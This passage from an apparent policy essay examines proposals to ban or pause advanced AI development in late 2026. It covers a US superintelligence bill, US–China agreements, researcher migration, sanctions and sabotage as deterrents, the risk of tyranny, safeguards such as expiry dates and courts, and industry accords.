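One national proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train or modify a system above 10²⁵ operations. Superintelligence would be illegal, and some reckless violations could carry up to 20 years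 in prison.

By this account, the bill regulates systems and does not restrict most research on methods. The graduate student's training run of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is about one eight-millionth of the limit, so she could keep working. During the pause, no American company could use her optimiser in a run above the limit, but a company in France or China could.

An agreement between the United States and China would close much of that gap. Peter Barnett thinks one is plausible because the two countries currently dominate both AI and world politics, and each could bring in its allies. The MIRI draft proposes such an agreement. Its weakness is legitimacy, since no other country would have a vote on the Executive Council at first.

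A treaty body like the IAEA gives smaller countries more influence. The agency's board has 35 members and can refer a violator to the UN Security Council. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response, so in practice a treaty body also depends on the great powers.

### Researchers who move abroad

Inspectors could interview known researchers regularly, but Peter Barnett warns that this would fail if the researchers moved to states that are hard to monitor or refuse to cooperate. A small fraction of them would be enough. Five percent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies is 250 people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the number critical to frontier development is in the hundreds.

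A government would have limited legal power over researchers who moved abroad. Extradition treaties normally apply only to acts that are crimes in both countries, so a host without a ban would have no duty to send them back. A country can extend its law to its own citizens abroad. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners, and a rule like this would stop covering them once they went home.

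A government could also stop researchers from leaving, as the Soviet Union did. That would severely restrict a few thousand people without requiring the government to watch the general public, but few democracies would accept it. Paying researchers to do other work at home would be cheaper and much less repressive.

The remaining option is to pressure the host. Andrea Miotti proposes in Persuasion that members of an agreement should respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence agencies. Export controls are the most promising of these, because 250 excellent researchers without chips could do little more than theory and small experiments. But they could still publish what they found, and someone with hidden chips elsewhere could use it.

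### Is a coalition that can coerce everyone a singleton?

Some critics argue that a coalition strong enough to impose a ban on every holdout would in effect be a single world authority. In one version of the argument, the coalition would have to be able to win a nuclear war and would need its own AI to process all the surveillance data.

Bostrom's definition has three parts, and the Executive Council in the MIRI draft does badly on two of them:

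- A single decision-making agency at the highest level. The council could count as one on the subject of AI for as long as the United States and China agreed. On trade, Taiwan and everything else, they would remain rivals.
- The ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. The council would not have this. If either country walked out, the other could not force it back without risking a nuclear war.
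- Effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The council could not tax anyone or move a border.

On paper, the UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action against almost any country, but the veto protects its five permanent members and their allies. Few people would call it a world government, and a coalition that could coerce every country except its leading members would be in a similar position.

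As long as a dangerous system needs thousands of chips, the coalition does not have to be able to coerce every holdout, though the critics also assume it does. It can ignore most countries that have few chips. As methods improve and chips spread, the coalition has to worry about more countries, so the argument for a single world authority becomes stronger the longer research continues.

A coalition could later become a singleton, most likely through its control over chips. If most of the economy ran on AI, the power to switch off chips would be comparable to the power to tax. The danger would be greatest if the enforcers exempted themselves from the ban, for example by keeping advanced AI for their own inspectors and armed forces. Nobody could then challenge them, and they would come close to meeting all three of Bostrom's criteria. A ban that also binds the governments enforcing it reduces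 this danger, but it leaves them with weaker tools for finding violators.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Suppose that a secret project would be worth G to a government if it succeeded. Other countries discover it with probability d, and if they do, they respond with probability f. Their response ends the project and imposes a further cost C. Cheating pays if

(1 − d × f) × G > d × f × C

With d = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the product is 0.3, and the punishment has to be more than 2.3 times G, the value of the project. If the other countries are 90% likely to respond, so that f = 0.9, the product is 0.54, and a punishment of about 0.85 times G is enough. A reputation for following through can therefore deter a government as effectively as a much harsher penalty.

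No trade embargo would cost enough to deter a government that believes AI will make it richer than the rest of the world combined, as Matthew Barnett thinks might happen to a lone developer. Sanctions also work slowly, while a large training run may take only a few months. Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but only after years of pressure, and they have not stopped North Korea, which has tested five more nuclear bombs since its first test in 2006.

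Sabotage and military attacks can work even when the potential gain is huge, because they reduce the chance of achieving it. Their record against nuclear programmes is mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger programme in secret.

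An attack would work better against chips than against methods. An air strike on a data centre would destroy hardware that a country under export controls might need years to replace. But the methods would survive in backup copies and in the researchers' memories. To eliminate what the researchers remember, an attacker would have to kill them, as Israel did with Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Even then, someone else could rediscover the methods.

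Peter Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, which would weaken deterrence. But he expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would also be worried enough to act against others.

That is plausible when the evidence is clear and the violator is weak, but less convincing in other cases. Attacking a nuclear-armed state might kill millions of people, whereas restraining a domestic company costs money. The evidence would often be ambiguous, especially for a project researching methods. Each member of the coalition would prefer that another member take the risk. The president who has to order an attack may not be the one who signed the agreement.

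Governments can reduce the last problem by agreeing on the response beforehand. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically if a participant complained of serious violations, unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them suspended, so Russia and China could not veto the return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The procedure solved the problem of follow-through, but inspectors still could not check Iran's uranium in November 2026.

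### Political conditions that could rule out restraint

Peter Barnett lists five political developments that could make it infeasible for governments to restrain AI, even if they had the technical means:

- Dependence. People, businesses and armies come to rely on AI, investors bet on further progress, and voters oppose any limit.
- Company influence. AI companies become richer and lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of their own persuasive AI systems.
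- Refusal of inspections. The major powers do not trust one another enough to open sensitive sites.
- Weak deterrence. States do not expect others to detect and punish violations.
- Geopolitical change. AI development spreads to more countries, fewer countries follow the United States or China, or those two go to war.

Barnett rates company influence, refusal of inspections and weak deterrence as reversible, and dependence and geopolitical change as difficult to reverse. Progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse. A government that cannot get an agreement today might get one in five years, but by then it would face every method researchers had published in the meantime. Barnett also thinks that refusal of inspections and weak deterrence could each directly cause restrictions on research to fail.

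Events in 2026 give mixed evidence on the first two items. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, so more investors now have a financial stake in the technology. Yet according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, American voters decided on about 45 local measures on data centres that month and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Most voters were worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes give little evidence of whether they would support a ban on research.

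### The danger of the cure

Belrose and Matthew Barnett fear that a world government set up to enforce a ban would become a permanent tyranny. Opponents of strict chip controls argue that, even without a world government, a politician who controlled the world's computing power could use it to stay in office for good, because the whole economy depends on it. They consider such a regime especially dangerous while many democracies are weakening, and say it could be worse than extinction if it meant vast suffering with no way out. On this view, drastic measures against one irreversible catastrophe can make another more likely, and people who treat a ban as the cautious choice overlook that risk.

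Opponents also reject the comparison with uranium. A government can track uranium to the power plant without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost anything, and nobody knows how to detect only the dangerous uses while leaving the others private. This is a strong objection to screening what people ask AI systems, but a weaker one to limiting very large training runs, which inspectors could enforce by counting chips or examining the work of a few companies.

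A government could abuse the system without reading anyone's messages. If a newspaper or an opposition party depended on chips with the remote off-switches that Plan A proposes, an official could silence it by claiming a safety problem.

Legitimate science could suffer as well. Scientists who thought the limits were too strict might have to do forbidden experiments to prove it, so a mistaken ban could be hard to correct. Officials might also favour scientists who agreed with them. In 1948, Stalin's government made Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity official doctrine, and Soviet biologists could not work openly on genetics again until the mid-1960s.

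The risk also adds up over time. Suppose, with an invented number, that the enforcement system has a 1% chance each year of coming under the control of a government that uses it for repression. Over five years the chance is about 5%, but over 50 years it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A short pause can therefore be a reasonable risk even if the same enforcement powers would be unacceptable for 50 years. But the inspectors, their budget and their files may outlast the need for them.

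### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a narrow mandate. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a proposal by Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists five tests that any new rule must pass. The rule must target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it must slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It must cost little even if the feared risks never appear, and it must not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. It also must not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A ban on general methods would have difficulty passing the first test, because the same optimiser could train a chatbot or a tumour detector.

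Expiry dates would force politicians to decide again whether to keep enforcement powers. The MIRI draft uses one for emergency changes. Such dates have a mixed record in the United States, where Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The government used one of the other two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk until Congress stopped this in 2015, and both lapsed in 2020. An expiry date may also encourage violators to stockpile chips and wait. Governments could avoid part of this problem by letting the most intrusive powers expire while keeping the limit on large training runs.

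Courts could approve searches one at a time, as Scher suggests. The closest American example is the court that authorises surveillance for foreign intelligence. In its first three decades or so, it turned down only about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications. Its defenders say that judges often made the government change an application before approving it. But for most of that time, the judges heard only from the government. A court for AI research would be a better check if the researcher, or a lawyer acting for her, could argue against the search.

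Automated checks could limit what inspectors learn. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that would measure the plutonium in a container and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors could check a warhead without learning its design. A program could similarly read a company's training code and report only whether it found a violation. If it could give only one pass or fail a day, even a dishonest inspector could use it to steal at most 365 bits a year, or about 46 characters of text.

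However, someone has to decide what turns the light red. A government that controlled the program could add a new offence, such as sharing banned political material, and nobody outside would notice. The United States and China could guard against this by requiring both governments to approve every change and letting each check that the approved version was running. Their mistrust would be useful because neither would want to help the other spy on its companies, but neither would necessarily object if the other used the program on its own people.

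### Where governments stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, no major government had banned research on general AI methods, and the United States was relying on companies' promises. Six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a standard way of testing.

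Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps could give outsiders some experience of auditing AI companies, which a ban would also need, but they do not limit any method.

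In September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they also expected to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this agreement, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither country has accepted inspections, and Trump said during the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

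Some of the pressure for limits now comes from inside the industry. In July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not take the lead. He proposes laws that would cover risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators inside companies and the general pace of progress, and would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. That limit could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

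A waiting period would slow research on methods without anyone having to define a forbidden method. But The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on chips for China and better protection for American "algorithmic secrets". He also wants to coordinate with China on safety. Doing both may be hard because China has less reason to accept limits that preserve an American lead.

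OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a language model's average loss, so a better model has a lower perplexity.

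A limit on perplexity would apply to the result of training, whether it came from more chips, better data or the student's optimiser, so officials would not have to judge her paper. But perplexity depends on the text used in the test, and it misses much of what a model learns in later stages of training. Developers also can't measure it until they have at least partly trained the model.

Fist and colleagues propose that the government specify when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move money and staff from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They are unsure whether pacing AI research would do more good than harm, so they mostly recommend preparations, such as better technology for verifying agreements. In contrast to the MIRI draft, they want companies to publish more about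 the science of AI progress, though some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. Their plan would need no new surveillance of the public, but it would do little about a company that took the money and secretly continued the research, or about a foreign government.

Supporters of a prohibition consider all this too weak. Casar answered Amodei by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the government to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement around the ban, though he concedes that Washington has little interest in such cooperation.

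The American bill was still in committee in early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump could still veto it, and an override would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

Critics doubt that any treaty would hold. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American protection of allies did far more than the treaty to stop others from getting them. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used AI against Taiwanese government websites, and that no sensible leader would give up such tools and trust others to punish an attacker.

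The count of four is slightly unfair, because Israel probably had its first bombs before the treaty came into force in 1970. Protection and inspections also worked together, since a country that relied on an ally could let inspectors show its neighbours that it had no bomb. It is harder to see what Washington could offer other governments in return for giving up better AI, since a promise of defence would not make up for lost economic growth. The MIRI draft offers them continued use of existing models, but this becomes less attractive the more they expect the next ones to be much better.
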